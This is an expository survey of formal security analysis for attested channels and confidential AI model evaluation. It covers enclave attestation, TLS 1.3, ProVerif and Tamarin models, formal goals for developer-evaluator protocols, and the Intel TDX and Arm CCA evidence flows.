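# Formal security analysis of attested channels and confidential AI evaluation protocols

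## Enclaves, attestation and protocol verifiers

Confidential AI evaluation means testing one party's secret AI model on another party's secret questions. The developer holds the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The evaluator holds test data that loses its value once the developer can train on it, and wants a score that the developer had no chance to fake. The model and the test data have to be on the same machine. The machine's operator, called the host, has physical access to it and may be the developer or the evaluator. Several chip makers sell processors that run a program in memory closed to the host and sign a statement identifying the program. Researchers use formal security analysis to study how far the two parties can rely on that statement and on the encrypted connections that carry their secrets. They describe the exchange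 of messages mathematically, then prove a security claim about it or find an attack.

### Enclaves and signed evidence

The shielded program is an enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment. Guttman and Ramsdell, in *Understanding Attestation*, define it as a thread with some memory, or a whole virtual machine, that the processor protects. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory before evicting it and decrypts it only to return it to the same enclave. Intel's SGX shields part of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield an entire virtual machine, which better suits a large model and the software around it.

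Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, explain that AMD's earlier designs accounted for a buggy hypervisor (the software a cloud company uses to run many virtual machines on one computer) but not for a malicious one. SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor as fully untrusted, able to tamper with memory tables or give the enclave false information about the system. The trusted computing base, every component that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold, still includes AMD's chip, its built-in security processor, and the microcode, bootloader, operating system and firmware that run there.

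Hidden memory is of little use to a developer who cannot tell which program is using it. While an enclave loads, the hardware therefore computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the code and configuration. The hardware later signs evidence containing that measurement. AMD's evidence also includes the enclave's policy, a chip identifier, the firmware version numbers and a field that the enclave can fill with its own data. Guttman and Ramsdell always include a public key in such data. The enclave generates a key pair on startup, keeps the private key and places the public key in the evidence, so that anyone holding the evidence can open a secure channel to that particular code.

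The remote party also needs a reason to believe that the attestation key belongs to a genuine chip. On AMD processors this is usually the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, which is derived from secrets unique to the chip and a digest of its firmware versions. The key changes when the firmware versions change, so a remote party can reject signatures from a chip that still runs unpatched firmware. An AMD signing key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the signing key, so a client with the root public key can check the whole chain. Cloud companies can instead use a provider-specific attestation key derived from a seed that AMD keeps. In Intel's original scheme for SGX, which Guttman and Ramsdell model in detail, a "quoting" enclave signed the evidence with a group signature, and the client asked an Intel server whether the signature was valid. The group signature prevented even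 Intel from learning which processor had signed.

The standard names for the participants come from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The attester produces evidence. The verifier compares it with reference values, such as the measurements of approved code, and issues a result. The relying party acts on the result, for instance by releasing a secret. Behind them stands the endorser, usually the manufacturer, whose certificate vouches for the attestation key. Under the "passport" model the attester obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to relying parties; under the "background-check" model the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. (This verifier is a participant in the protocol. Protocol verifiers such as ProVerif and Tamarin are software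 for proving theorems about protocols.)

One of the document's use cases resembles an AI evaluation. A manufacturer stores an encrypted machine-learning model on its customers' devices and releases the decryption key only after a protected environment on the device passes attestation. In an evaluation, the developer and the evaluator both have secrets to protect, so both are relying parties, and each has good reason to run its own verifier. Both must also examine the evaluation code beforehand, because a measurement identifies the code but doesn't show what it does.

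A valid certificate chain shows that some genuine chip signed the evidence, which may not be enough for the parties. Birkholz and colleagues warn against granting access on the basis of such a chain alone when it matters which device is at the other end. They point out that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a machine on one's own premises may deserve trust when the same model in someone else's building does not. They propose that the verifier store the keys of individual approved machines, or that the owner run an endorser that vouches only for those machines. Neither remedy solves the problem for an evaluator whose test data is going to a machine in the developer's data centre, because the developer still has physical access to the approved machine.

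### The TLS 1.3 handshake

The secrets normally reach the enclave over a network connection protected by Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web pages. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) defines the current standard, a minor update compatible with the earlier text. In an evaluation, the developer or the evaluator would typically be the client and the enclave would be the server.

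The client first sends a ClientHello message containing a random number and a key share. In the common Diffie-Hellman method, the client picks a secret number x and sends g^x as its key share. Here g is a public constant in a group where recovering x from g^x is infeasible. The server picks its own secret y and sends g^y in its ServerHello. Both sides can now compute g^xy, but an eavesdropper who has seen only g^x and g^y cannot. All later messages are encrypted. However, the client does not yet know whether g^y came from the server or was substituted by an attacker in the middle.

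The server then authenticates itself. It sends a certificate, which links a public key to an identity, followed by a CertificateVerify message, which contains a signature over a hash of the transcript up to and including the certificate. The signature is made with the matching private key. Both key shares are in the transcript, so if an attacker has swapped one of them, the client computes a different hash and the signature check fails. The server ends with Finished, a message authentication code (a keyed checksum) over the same transcript plus the signature. Its key is derived from the shared secret, so a correct Finished confirms that the sender holds that secret and saw the same messages. The client checks all this and returns its own Finished. It sends a certificate and signature only if the server asked for them.

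TLS changes keys as the handshake advances. With two intermediate steps left out, the client's side of the key schedule runs as follows:

```
handshake secret          = Extract(early secret, g^xy)
client handshake secret   = Derive(handshake secret, "c hs traffic",
                                   ClientHello ... ServerHello)
main secret               = Extract(handshake secret, 0)
client application secret = Derive(main secret, "c ap traffic",
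                                   ClientHello ... server Finished)
```

Extract mixes new secret material into the old. Derive produces a secret for one purpose from a label and a hash of the listed messages. The server has a parallel pair with its own labels. Handshake secrets depend only on the two hello messages, so both ends can compute them before the server has proved its identity. Application secrets depend on the transcript through the server's Finished, and they protect the client's application data. This difference matters for attested TLS, which combines a TLS connection with evidence about its endpoint. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, traces attacks on several designs to evidence tied to a server that had not yet authenticated itself.

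Rescorla lists several properties of a completed handshake, including that both ends hold the same session keys, that an attacker who fully controls the network does not learn them, and that nobody has made the two ends use weaker algorithms. If both ends erase their temporary secrets, someone who later steals the server's signing key cannot decrypt a recording of the session.

TLS identifies an endpoint by its possession of a private key. The standard leaves applications to interpret certificates, and the handshake does not check what program is running at the other end or on what hardware. If a host copied the enclave's private key, it could answer new connections itself and pass every TLS check. If a proxy ends one connection and opens another, the guarantees apply only to each connection separately. TLS does not conceal the length of the data it carries unless the endpoints add padding,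 so an observer may learn how long the evaluator's questions are. In the optional mode where a returning client sends data with its first message, TLS offers no guarantee against an attacker resending that data on another connection.

### The symbolic model and its attacker

Flaws in such protocols usually come from messages that an attacker moves to a place where the designers did not expect them, rather than from broken ciphers. The symbolic model, which goes back to Dolev and Yao, is built to find these flaws. *Symbolic verification of Apple's Find My location-tracking protocol* (Sundararajan and Rithwik, 2025) describes the model. Messages are algebraic terms rather than strings of bits, and cryptography is perfect, so nobody can decrypt without the key, forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash. Equations define what the operations do. For example, sdec(senc(u, v), v) =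 u means that decrypting with the key v recovers a message u that was encrypted with v, and no other equation lets anyone recover u. The attacker controls the network and can block, alter, redirect and inject messages, pose as a legitimate party and start new sessions.

The modeller still has to specify which keys the attacker lacks. Guttman and Ramsdell separate the assumption that only the intended holder can use a key from the assumption that the holder uses it only as the protocol prescribes. The phrase "uncompromised key" tends to blur the two. For a key inside an enclave, the second is an assumption about the enclave's code. They also model the hardware's behaviour as axioms, one of which is that a processor with an uncompromised secret produces attestations only for enclaves that really exist on it. As they acknowledge, their analysis derives the consequences of these axioms but provides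 no evidence that the axioms are true. A known attack on SGX had already falsified one of them. The same caution applies to every symbolic proof about enclaves, including those in which the modeller gives the attacker some of the keys.

Analysts mostly check two kinds of claims in this model. One kind is the correspondence property, which has the form "whenever this event happens, that event happened earlier, with the same data". *Automatic Verification of Correspondences* (2008) describes the original use, which was authentication. If B finishes a run believing that the partner was A, then A must have taken part in a run with B. Secrecy of a key can be stated in the same form, by requiring that the attacker never learns the key unless an earlier event revealed it.

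Some secrets need an equivalence property, which says that an attacker cannot tell two versions of a system apart. Suppose the correct answer to one of the evaluator's questions is either "yes" or "no". The protocol should look the same to the attacker with either answer. Requiring that the attacker never learn the word "yes" would make no sense, because everyone knows it. Equivalence fails if the evaluator encrypts the bare word under a public key with no added randomness, because the attacker can encrypt both words and see which result matches.

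### How ProVerif and Tamarin work

Both tools aim at proofs that cover any number of simultaneous sessions. The tutorial *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017) explains that this problem is undecidable in general, which means that no program can give a correct answer for every protocol in finite time. The two tools deal with this limit in different ways.

ProVerif takes a description of the participants as small communicating programs, in a notation named the applied pi calculus. Blanchet, in *Modeling and Verifying Security Protocols with the Applied Pi Calculus and ProVerif*, describes how the tool translates them automatically into Horn clauses, logical rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". For an enclave that signs any value x together with its measurement m under the attestation key ak, the clause is:

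```
attacker(x)  →  attacker(sign(<x, m>, ak))
```

The clause means that an attacker who knows x can obtain the signature on the pair. To test whether a secret is safe, ProVerif tries to derive attacker(secret) from all the clauses. If no derivation exists, the property holds. A derivation may not correspond to a real attack, because clauses can be reused without limit and the translation does not preserve how often a step can occur. Suppose an enclave releases either test set A or test set B, as the requester chooses, and then stops. The translation produces one clause for A and another for B, but none that represents the stop. ProVerif can therefore derive that the attacker obtains both sets, although the real enclave releases only one.

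These errors can produce false alarms but not false proofs. They may also be rare in ordinary protocols. Blanchet (2022), in a set of slides titled *ProVerif*, reports no false attacks in tests of secrecy and authentication on examples from the literature, with running times from under a tenth of a second for small examples to a few minutes for complex ones. False attacks are more likely in evaluation protocols that count queries or issue one-time permits, because those protocols depend on the state that the clauses lose. Blanchet, Cheval and Cortier (2022), in *ProVerif with Lemmas, Induction, Fast Subsumption, and Much More*, added lemmas, proof by induction and natural numbers, which let the user supply some of the missing information. ProVerif can still fail to terminate. It can also prove equivalences, but the version that Cheval and Blanchet start from in *Proving More Observational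 Equivalences with ProVerif* handles only pairs of programs with the same structure and different messages.

Tamarin keeps track of state by modelling the whole system as a bag of facts that rules rewrite, as its manual explains in *Model Specification using Rules*. Each rule lists the facts it needs, the events it records and the facts it produces. Applying a rule removes the ordinary facts it uses but leaves persistent facts, which are marked with an exclamation point. A model of the enclave with two test sets would start with one ordinary "may release" fact. The first release would consume that fact, so Tamarin would find no run in which the attacker gets both test sets.

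To prove a property, Tamarin assumes it is false and searches for a run that violates it. If Tamarin can complete such a run, it has found an attack. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, the record of the search is a proof. The search may also never terminate, and preventing this in large models takes human work. Paradžik and colleagues wrote scripts to tell Tamarin which open goal to try first, and proved supporting lemmas to help prove the main ones.

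### A worked example: one nonce, one signature

The smallest useful attestation protocol has two messages. A client sends a nonce, a random number that it uses once. The enclave returns a signature on the nonce and its measurement. In slightly simplified Tamarin notation:

```
rule Client_start:
  [ Fr(~s), Fr(~n) ]
  --[ Started(~s) ]->
  [ Out(~n), Waiting(~s, ~n) ]

rule Enclave_sign:
  [ In(n), !Enclave(m, ak) ]
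  --[ Attested(n, m) ]->
  [ Out(sign(<n, m>, ak)) ]

rule Client_accept:
  [ In(sign(<n, m>, ak)), Waiting(s, n), !Expected(m, pk(ak)) ]
  --[ Accepted(s, n, m) ]->
  [ ]
```

Fr creates a fresh random value, and In and Out are the network, which the attacker controls. The label s identifies one run of the client and never leaves it. A set-up rule, omitted here, creates the attestation key ak, publishes its public half pk(ak) and tells the client which measurement to expect. The correspondence property is that an acceptance implies an attestation of the same nonce and measurement, made after the client's run began:

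```
∀ s n m #k #i.  Started(s)@k ∧ Accepted(s, n, m)@i
   ⇒  ∃ #j.  Attested(n, m)@j  ∧  k < j  ∧  j < i
```

The proof can be followed by hand. The client accepts only if the network has delivered sign(<n, m>, ak). The attacker cannot have made that signature, because no rule outputs ak. It must have come from Enclave_sign, which recorded Attested(n, m) before the client accepted. Enclave_sign needed n as input, and n did not exist until the client's run created it, so the attestation also came after the run started.

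Now delete the nonce. The client sends a fixed request, the enclave signs m alone, and the events become Attested(m) and Accepted(s, m). A tool asked to prove the same property would report a run with three events:

1. The attacker sends the request itself and keeps the enclave's reply. The trace records Attested(m).
2. Some time later the client begins a run and sends its request. The trace records Started(s).
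3. The attacker blocks the request and answers with the stored signature. The trace records Accepted(s, m), with no attestation since the start.

This is a replay attack. The host could have shut down the enclave and loaded different code between the first two steps, and the client would still accept the old measurement.

The result depends on how the analyst states the property. Without the condition k < j, the property requires only that some attestation preceded the acceptance. The protocol without a nonce satisfies this, so a tool would report success even though an attacker can defeat the protocol by replaying a recorded attestation.

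Nonces are one of three ways of showing freshness that Birkholz and colleagues describe. The others are signed timestamps, which need a trustworthy clock that many enclaves lack, and epoch identifiers, which need a third party to distribute them to everyone. Birkholz and colleagues note that a nonce shows only that the signature is recent, so a measurement taken at launch may be hours old when the hardware signs it. A nonce also doesn't identify the machine that answers. An attacker can forward the client's nonce to a genuine enclave elsewhere and relay the answer back. The property above still holds throughout that run because it has no term for the connection or for the computer at the far end.

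## What a two-party evaluation must guarantee, stated formally

A protocol verifier can check the wishes of the developer and the evaluator only after an analyst has turned them into claims about events.

### Participants and events

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that can serve as the outline of a run. Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the MLCommons consortium, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) acted as evaluator. One party launches the enclave, both check its evidence, and both upload their private files and code. The enclave runs the code only after both have approved it. The pilot took place in Google's cloud and relied on Google's services to verify the evidence, so Google was developer, host and verifier.

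A formal model of such a run has a developer D with weights w, an evaluator E with test data t, an enclave on a machine c, and a host. The attacker controls the network and the host. For goals that protect the developer, the attacker also plays the evaluator, and for goals that protect the evaluator it also plays the developer. Five events are enough to state the goals:

```
Approve(P, r, m, q)        party P approves measurement m and release rule q
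Ready(c, m, k)             an enclave with measurement m on machine c creates public key k
Supply(P, r, c, m, k, h)   P fixes its input with commitment h and sends it under key k
Ran(c, r, d, v)            the enclave computes the result v
Accept(P, r, c, d, v)      P accepts v as the result of the run
```

P is either D or E. The label r identifies the run and contains a fresh random number from each party. The release rule q determines what may leave the enclave and who receives it. d stands for the terms of the run, <m, q, hD, hE>, where hD and hE are the two parties' commitments.

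A commitment is a value that fixes an input without revealing it, such as a hash of the input together with a random number. The random number stops anyone from hashing a guess and comparing. The events need commitments because the evaluator never sees w and the developer never sees t, so neither could record the other's input directly. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for testing models inside Amazon's enclaves that puts plain hashes of the model and test data into the attested result. A user can then check later that a service is running the audited model. But because plain hashes include no random number, anyone holding a candidate copy of the model or the test data can confirm a match.

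The Approve event records a party's decision, regardless of how well the party made it. In the Google pilot, some of the inference code was proprietary, and AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing it could not inspect all of the code. A formal model would record the same Approve event if AVERI had read every line.

### Sending secrets to the right enclave

Each party takes its greatest risk when it sends its input. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) puts the requirement simply: the environment that the client approves must also be the one that receives its plaintext. In terms of the events above:

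```
Supply(P, r, c, m, k, h)  ⇒  Ready(c, m, k)
```

The formula must hold for all values of its variables, and the event on the right must happen first. Each shared variable rules out a different failure. Without m, the party might send its secret to code it never approved. Without k, the attacker could mount a relay attack, in which it shows the party genuine evidence from an enclave while the connection ends at the attacker's key.

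Without c, the attacker could mount a diversion attack, in which the party reaches a genuine enclave on the wrong machine, perhaps one in the attacker's laboratory. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) connects this attack to designs that replace the goals of TLS with those of attestation, so the client checks the server's software but no longer authenticates the server. To check c, the party needs an identity for the physical machine that does not come from the attestation key. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) models this identity as a long-term key in a separate security chip, with a certificate for each machine.

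### Agreement on program, inputs and result

After the run, each party needs to know that the result it holds came from the run it approved. Authentication claims of this kind come in several strengths, which Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, put in order. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, restate the levels as formulas that Tamarin can check. Suppose that A completes a run, apparently with B:

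| Level | What A may conclude |
|---|---|
| Aliveness | B has run the protocol at some time, perhaps with someone else |
| Weak agreement | B has run the protocol, apparently with A |
| Non-injective agreement | B has run the protocol, apparently with A, and both had the same data |
| Injective agreement | The same, and no other completed run relies on that run of B |

A badly designed evaluation can illustrate the difference between weak agreement and agreement on data. Suppose the enclave signs the run label and the parties' names but sends the score without signing it.

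1. The enclave tests the model and computes a score of 62%. The trace records Ran with 62.
2. The attacker changes the score to 91% on its way to the evaluator and leaves the signature alone.
3. The evaluator checks the signature, which is valid. The trace records Accept with 91.

Weak agreement holds because the enclave did run the protocol with this evaluator, but non-injective agreement fails because no Ran event contains 91. If the signature left out hD instead, the developer could pass off one model's score as another's.

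An evaluation therefore needs agreement on everything that gives the score its meaning:

```
Accept(P, r, c, <m, q, hD, hE>, v)
  ⇒  Ran(c, r, <m, q, hD, hE>, v)  ∧  v = out(m, q, w, t)
     ∧ Approve(D, r, m, q)  ∧  Approve(E, r, m, q)
     ∧ ∃ k.  Supply(D, r, c, m, k, hD)  ∧  Supply(E, r, c, m, k, hE)
```

Here w and t are the two committed inputs, and out(m, q, w, t) is what the approved program releases under rule q. If one party is dishonest, the attacker acts in its place, and the analyst drops that party's Approve and Supply events from the formula. That party's commitment still binds it to one input.

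*Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) is a partial precedent. It reports a Tamarin analysis of cloud functions, small programs that a cloud company runs on request. The analysis covers secrecy and a form of authenticity in which attested results match correct execution on validated inputs. Tamarin treats a function such as `out` as a symbol with no contents, so a proof can establish that the score came from the approved program and the agreed inputs, but not that the program grades fairly.

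Lowe's levels assume that each side knows the other's identity, but a TLS server usually doesn't know the client's. Wilson and colleagues therefore add one-way versions, in which B agrees on the data but may be wrong about A's identity. One-way agreement is enough for an evaluator accepting a score, because the data includes the evaluator's own commitment, so the run used its questions even if the enclave misidentified the sender. The developer needs a stronger guarantee, because anyone who can supply questions and receive the output learns something about the model. The enclave must therefore check that the questions come from the evaluator the developer agreed to.

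The two parties' records should also match each other. Sardar uses a "correlation property" for attested TLS, which requires two events that share one parameter to share another as well. If the release rule gives both parties the same result, the equivalent here is:

```
Accept(D, r, c, d, v)  ∧  Accept(E, r, c', d', v')  ⇒  c = c'  ∧  d = d'  ∧  v = v'
```

The developer and the evaluator then cannot accept different scores from the same run. The formula also holds if only one of them ever accepts a score.

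### Freshness and one result per run

Non-injective agreement permits replays. Suppose an evaluator repeats a test to see whether the score is stable, and the attacker answers the second request with a copy of the first reply. The data match a genuine run, but the evaluator now has two results from one run. Wilson and colleagues find this gap in an earlier analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3, which proved one-way non-injective agreement. They argue that proving the absence of replay attacks requires the injective property, but do not suggest that such attacks on TLS exist.

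Injective agreement still allows what Wilson and colleagues call a preplay attack, in which the attacker obtains the answer before anyone has asked the question. If the parties numbered their runs instead of using random labels, a host could have the approved enclave produce an answer for run 8 in advance, then load different code and wait for the evaluator to start run 8. Freshness excludes this by requiring the computation to follow the party's approval:

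```
Accept(P, r, c, <m, q, hD, hE>, v)
  ⇒  ∃ #k #j.  Approve(P, r, m, q)@k  ∧  Ran(c, r, <m, q, hD, hE>, v)@j  ∧  k < j
```

Wilson and colleagues prove that a protocol with injective agreement also has this kind of recency if the initiator starts every run with a new, unpredictable number. They also prove that the analyst need not state that Ran came before Accept. If Ran could come after Accept, the attacker could drop every message after the acceptance to produce a run in which Ran never came, and the tool would report that as an attack.

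One accepted result per run takes two more formulas:

```
Ran(c, r, d, v)@i  ∧  Ran(c', r, d', v')@j  ⇒  i = j
Accept(P, r, c, d, v)@i  ∧  Accept(P, r, c', d', v')@j  ⇒  i = j
```

Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so scores vary between runs. A host that could repeat a run under the same label could keep the best score. It might do so by rolling the enclave back to an earlier state, which Schnabl and colleagues assume their attacker can do. If the enclave kept its record of used labels only in its own state, the rollback would erase it. Schnabl and colleagues leave replay prevention out of the protocols they print, but note that real implementations need it.

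These formulas do not limit the number of separate runs. Trask and colleagues cite the case of an AI company that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the best score. Twenty-seven evaluations, each with its own label, would satisfy every formula above. The evaluator would know about all 27 because it approved each one, but a reader of the published score would not.

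### Secrecy up to the permitted result

The simplest secrecy goal is that the attacker never obtains the weights w or the test questions t. A protocol needs this property, but could satisfy it while revealing half the weights. Equivalence is stricter and would require that the evaluator cannot distinguish a run with w from a run with other weights w'. No useful evaluation can meet this requirement, because if w scores 62% and w' scores 91%, the evaluator can tell them apart by the score. The developer can likewise learn something about the questions from how well its model did.

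*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the attainable goal in words: each side learns nothing about the other's secret except the final result. The formal version requires equivalence only between runs that release the same thing:

```
weights:   out_E(w, t) = out_E(w', t)   ⇒   Run(w, t)  ≈_E  Run(w', t)
tests:     out_D(w, t) = out_D(w, t')   ⇒   Run(w, t)  ≈_D  Run(w, t')
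```

Here out_E is the part of the output that the evaluator receives under rule q, and ≈_E means that the evaluator cannot tell the two runs apart, even with the help of the host and the network. The symbols with D have the same meaning for the developer. A dishonest evaluator chooses its own questions, so the property for weights must hold for every t it might submit. If an independent host receives no output under q, all runs must look alike to that host, whatever the inputs.

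Researchers on electronic voting had already faced this problem, since an election result depends on every secret vote. Delaune, Kremer and Ryan (2009) analysed vote privacy as an equivalence in *Verifying Privacy-type Properties of Electronic Voting Protocols*. The usual test compares two elections that differ only in that two voters have swapped votes. The tally is the same, so an observer should see no difference. Evaluations have no standard equivalent of this swap for model weights, so the analyst has to specify which pairs of models produce the same output.

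*Alpha-Beta Privacy* states the requirement without using pairs. A formula α describes the information that the protocol releases on purpose, and a second formula, β, describes what the attacker has observed. The attacker must not learn anything that does not follow logically from α. *Private Authentication with Alpha-Beta Privacy* (Fernet and Mödersheim, 2023) gives the example of an election in which every vote is 0 or 1 and the votes add up to 42.

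A ten-question test works the same way. Let each a be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose the enclave releases a total of 7:

```
α  =  a1, ..., a10 ∈ {0, 1}  ∧  a1 + ... + a10 = 7
```

There are 120 ways to get seven answers right out of ten. If the evaluator can rule out even one of them, for example because the timing of the replies shows that the model got question 3 wrong, the protocol has leaked more than α. If the total is 10, the evaluator knows that every answer was correct, but the protocol has still leaked nothing beyond the permitted result.

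The property is therefore only as strict as the release rule, which the parties must choose and write into the specification as a parameter. Existing systems use different rules. In the Google pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff graded them, so the evaluator received full answers. Schnabl and colleagues publish one aggregate score in a public log. Either system could satisfy the formulas with its own q, but so could one that releases whatever the evaluator's code prints, even if the code prints the weights.

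A careful rule limits how much information is released as well as what type. A score in whole percentage points has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits, but a thousand such scores could carry more than 6,600. That is tiny compared with the information in billions of weights, but a developer who submitted specially built models could use it to extract several test questions. In *Logic for Privacy*, Mödersheim lets α grow with every deliberate release, which suits a series of evaluations because the analyst has to count the total released across all runs.

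The rule must also list the side information that the parties will tolerate leaking, such as message lengths and running time. A symbolic model includes these only if the modeller adds them, so a proof that omits them does not show that they are harmless. Noninterference proofs about the program's code address whether the program itself follows the rule. Cryptographers express the same goal by comparing the protocol with an imaginary trusted party that takes both inputs and returns only the permitted outputs.

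### Why availability is not a goal

None of the formulas requires a run to finish, because no protocol can guarantee a result when the attacker can block every message and the host can cut the power. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks from their threat model. Trask and colleagues accept that whoever launches the enclave can switch it off, and describe this as the launcher's only special privilege.

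A protocol in which nothing ever happens would satisfy every goal. Analysts guard against this by also checking that the tool can find at least one complete run in which both parties accept. In practice, a developer who is also the host could see a low score and shut down the enclave before the evaluator receives it. A release rule that sends the score to the evaluator first makes this harder. The parties can also agree in advance to report every aborted run.

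### Comparison with the IETF's goals for attested connections

The IETF's SEAT working group is designing a standard way to combine attestation with TLS. Its draft list of ten security goals, edited by an engineer at the chip designer Arm, is Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*. It covers the connection well and the evaluation hardly at all:

| Evaluation goal | Closest goal in the IETF draft |
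|---|---|
| Inputs go to the approved enclave's key | Evidence tied to the specific connection |
| Inputs go to the intended machine | Evidence tied to the infrastructure provider's machine identifier |
| Freshness | Fresh evidence for each attestation, with no requirement on the age of a result |
| Agreement on program, inputs and result | None beyond the measurements in the evidence |
| One accepted result per run | None |
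| Secrecy of weights and tests up to the permitted result | None |

The draft's privacy goal covers only the use of evidence to track devices and what a third-party verifier learns about who is connecting to whom. Several other goals are practical, such as low overhead and a way for the two ends to discover which evidence formats they share. One practical goal that matters for long evaluations is that a client should be able to request new evidence during a connection. Mihalcea concedes that, to the working group's knowledge, no current system can assure a client that later configuration changes will comply with its policy. The draft leaves appraisal policies out of scope, so the parties have to decide for themselves which measurements to approve.

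Research on individual protocols has a similar focus. *PRA-TLS* (2026) sets four goals for a Tamarin analysis, covering the freshness, integrity and authenticity of evidence and its binding to the host's identity. Sardar presented a list of goals to the SEAT group in November 2025, in *Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, and one discussion question was whether the group wanted any other verifiable goals.

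The "data clean room", in which several organisations send sensitive data to an enclave for joint analysis, is the draft's closest use case to an AI evaluation. Each provider must check the enclave before sending data, and users of the results must check it too. If the parties check separately, a host could start two copies of the approved enclave, connect the developer to one and the evaluator to the other, and feed its own questions to the copy that holds the model. Both connections could meet every goal in the draft, because each ends at a genuine enclave running approved code on the intended machine. Only the agreement goal, which requires both parties to have approved and supplied inputs to the same run, rules out this attack.

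## Intel TDX and Arm CCA attestation analysed in ProVerif

A developer about to send its weights to an enclave can learn what code is running there only from signed evidence. Several components of the machine help produce that evidence, each with its own keys, and trusting the wrong one can make the evidence worthless. *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, IEEE Access, 2024) uses ProVerif to analyse attestation in Intel's TDX and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), both of which shield whole virtual machines. The paper studies the mechanisms that come with the hardware, before they are combined with TLS.

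### How TDX produces evidence

In TDX, the enclave is a virtual machine called the guest. Guests run under the TDX module, Intel software that the processor shields from the host. Two small SGX enclaves on the same machine handle the signing. The quoting enclave signs the evidence, which Intel calls a quote, and the provisioning certification enclave (PCE) certifies the quoting enclave's key.

Sardar (2024), in a talk on the paper, diagrams the whole sequence. It begins with an initialization phase, before any client has asked for evidence:

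1. The quoting enclave generates a key pair, the attestation key AK.
2. It asks the processor for a report on itself. The report contains a hash of AK's public half and a message authentication code (MAC) that only the same processor can check.
3. It passes the report and the public key to the PCE, which checks the MAC with a key obtained from the processor.
4. The PCE signs the report with its own key, the PCK. The signed report serves as AK's certificate.

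Intel's certificates vouch for the PCK in turn. The chain ends at Intel's root key, whose public half the verifier already has. The machine can now answer challenges:

1. The verifier sends the guest a nonce.
2. The guest generates a key pair, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and asks the TDX module for a report containing that hash.
3. The TDX module gathers the guest's measurements and configuration, hashes them, and sends both hashes to the processor.
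4. The processor adds its firmware version and a hash of the TDX module's own measurements, then computes a MAC over the result.
5. The TDX module attaches the full measurements and returns the report to the guest.
6. The guest gives the report to the host, which carries it to the quoting enclave.
7. The quoting enclave has the processor check the MAC, and itself checks that the attached measurements match the hashes.
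8. It signs the contents with AK and adds the certificates. The quote travels back through the host and the guest to the verifier.
9. The verifier checks the signatures, the nonce and the measurements.

The host handles the report in step 6 and can alter it, but cannot compute a new MAC. Both checks in step 7 are necessary because the MAC covers only the hashes. If the quoting enclave skipped the hash comparison, the host could take a valid report on a guest running the host's code, attach the measurements of the approved evaluation code, and receive a signed quote for them.

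Sardar, Fossati and Frost (2023) point out in *SoK* that the IETF's attestation architecture does not cover this local stage, in which one part of a machine attests to another. An analyst who starts from the standard roles of attester and verifier could easily miss it.

### Arm's platform and realm tokens

Arm calls a shielded virtual machine a realm. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) manages the realms. A hardware component called Hardware Enforced Security (HES) records what the machine loaded when it started. The evidence consists of two signed tokens, one describing the platform and the other the realm. Sardar, Fossati and Frost and the IETF's *CCA Reference Attestation Token* (2025), a draft standard, describe the steps between them:

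1. While the machine boots, the HES records measurements of its firmware, including the RMM.
2. The HES generates a key pair, the realm attestation key RAK, and hands it to the RMM over a trusted channel.
3. The HES signs the platform token with the platform attestation key, CPAK. The token contains the boot measurements and a hash of RAK's public half.
4. A verifier sends a nonce to the realm, which passes it to the RMM.
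5. The RMM puts the nonce, the realm's measurements and RAK's public half into the realm token and signs it with RAK.
6. The realm sends both tokens to the verifier.

The verifier checks the platform token with the public half of the CPAK. It then checks that the hash in that token matches the key in the realm token, and that this key signed the nonce. Only this hash binds the two tokens together. Without it, an attacker could combine a platform token from an uncompromised machine with a realm token signed with the attacker's own key.

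The CCA model assumes that the channel from the HES to the RMM is secure and that the verifier already has the right public CPAK. Because of the second assumption, the model does not cover how the verifier obtains the key, which TDX handles through the certificate chain.

### Building models from incomplete documents

Neither Intel nor Arm had formally specified its attestation protocol. Sardar, Fossati and Frost counted about 1,500 pages of TDX specifications in ordinary prose, which depend on an SGX-era processor manual of about 5,000 more pages. But they found no specification of how Intel provisions a machine with its keys, the exact structure of a quote or of AK's certificate, or how the processor derives the key for local reports.

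According to the project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the modellers filled such gaps from their experience with SGX and from long discussions with Intel and Arm. The proofs therefore apply to the protocol as the four modellers reconstructed it. Fossati and Frost worked at Arm during the project, and the fourth author, Xiong, is a research engineer there, so the team had inside knowledge of Arm's design but largely lacked it for Intel's.

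The TDX model builds on several earlier ones. In 2020 Sardar and co-workers at TU Dresden modelled SGX's two attestation schemes in separate papers. The original scheme uses group signatures, and its successor, Data Center Attestation Primitives, lets a data centre run its own attestation service. *Formal Foundations for SCONE attestation and Intel SGX Data Center Attestation Primitives* (Sardar and Fetzer, 2022) extended the work to SCONE, a framework for running applications inside SGX enclaves.

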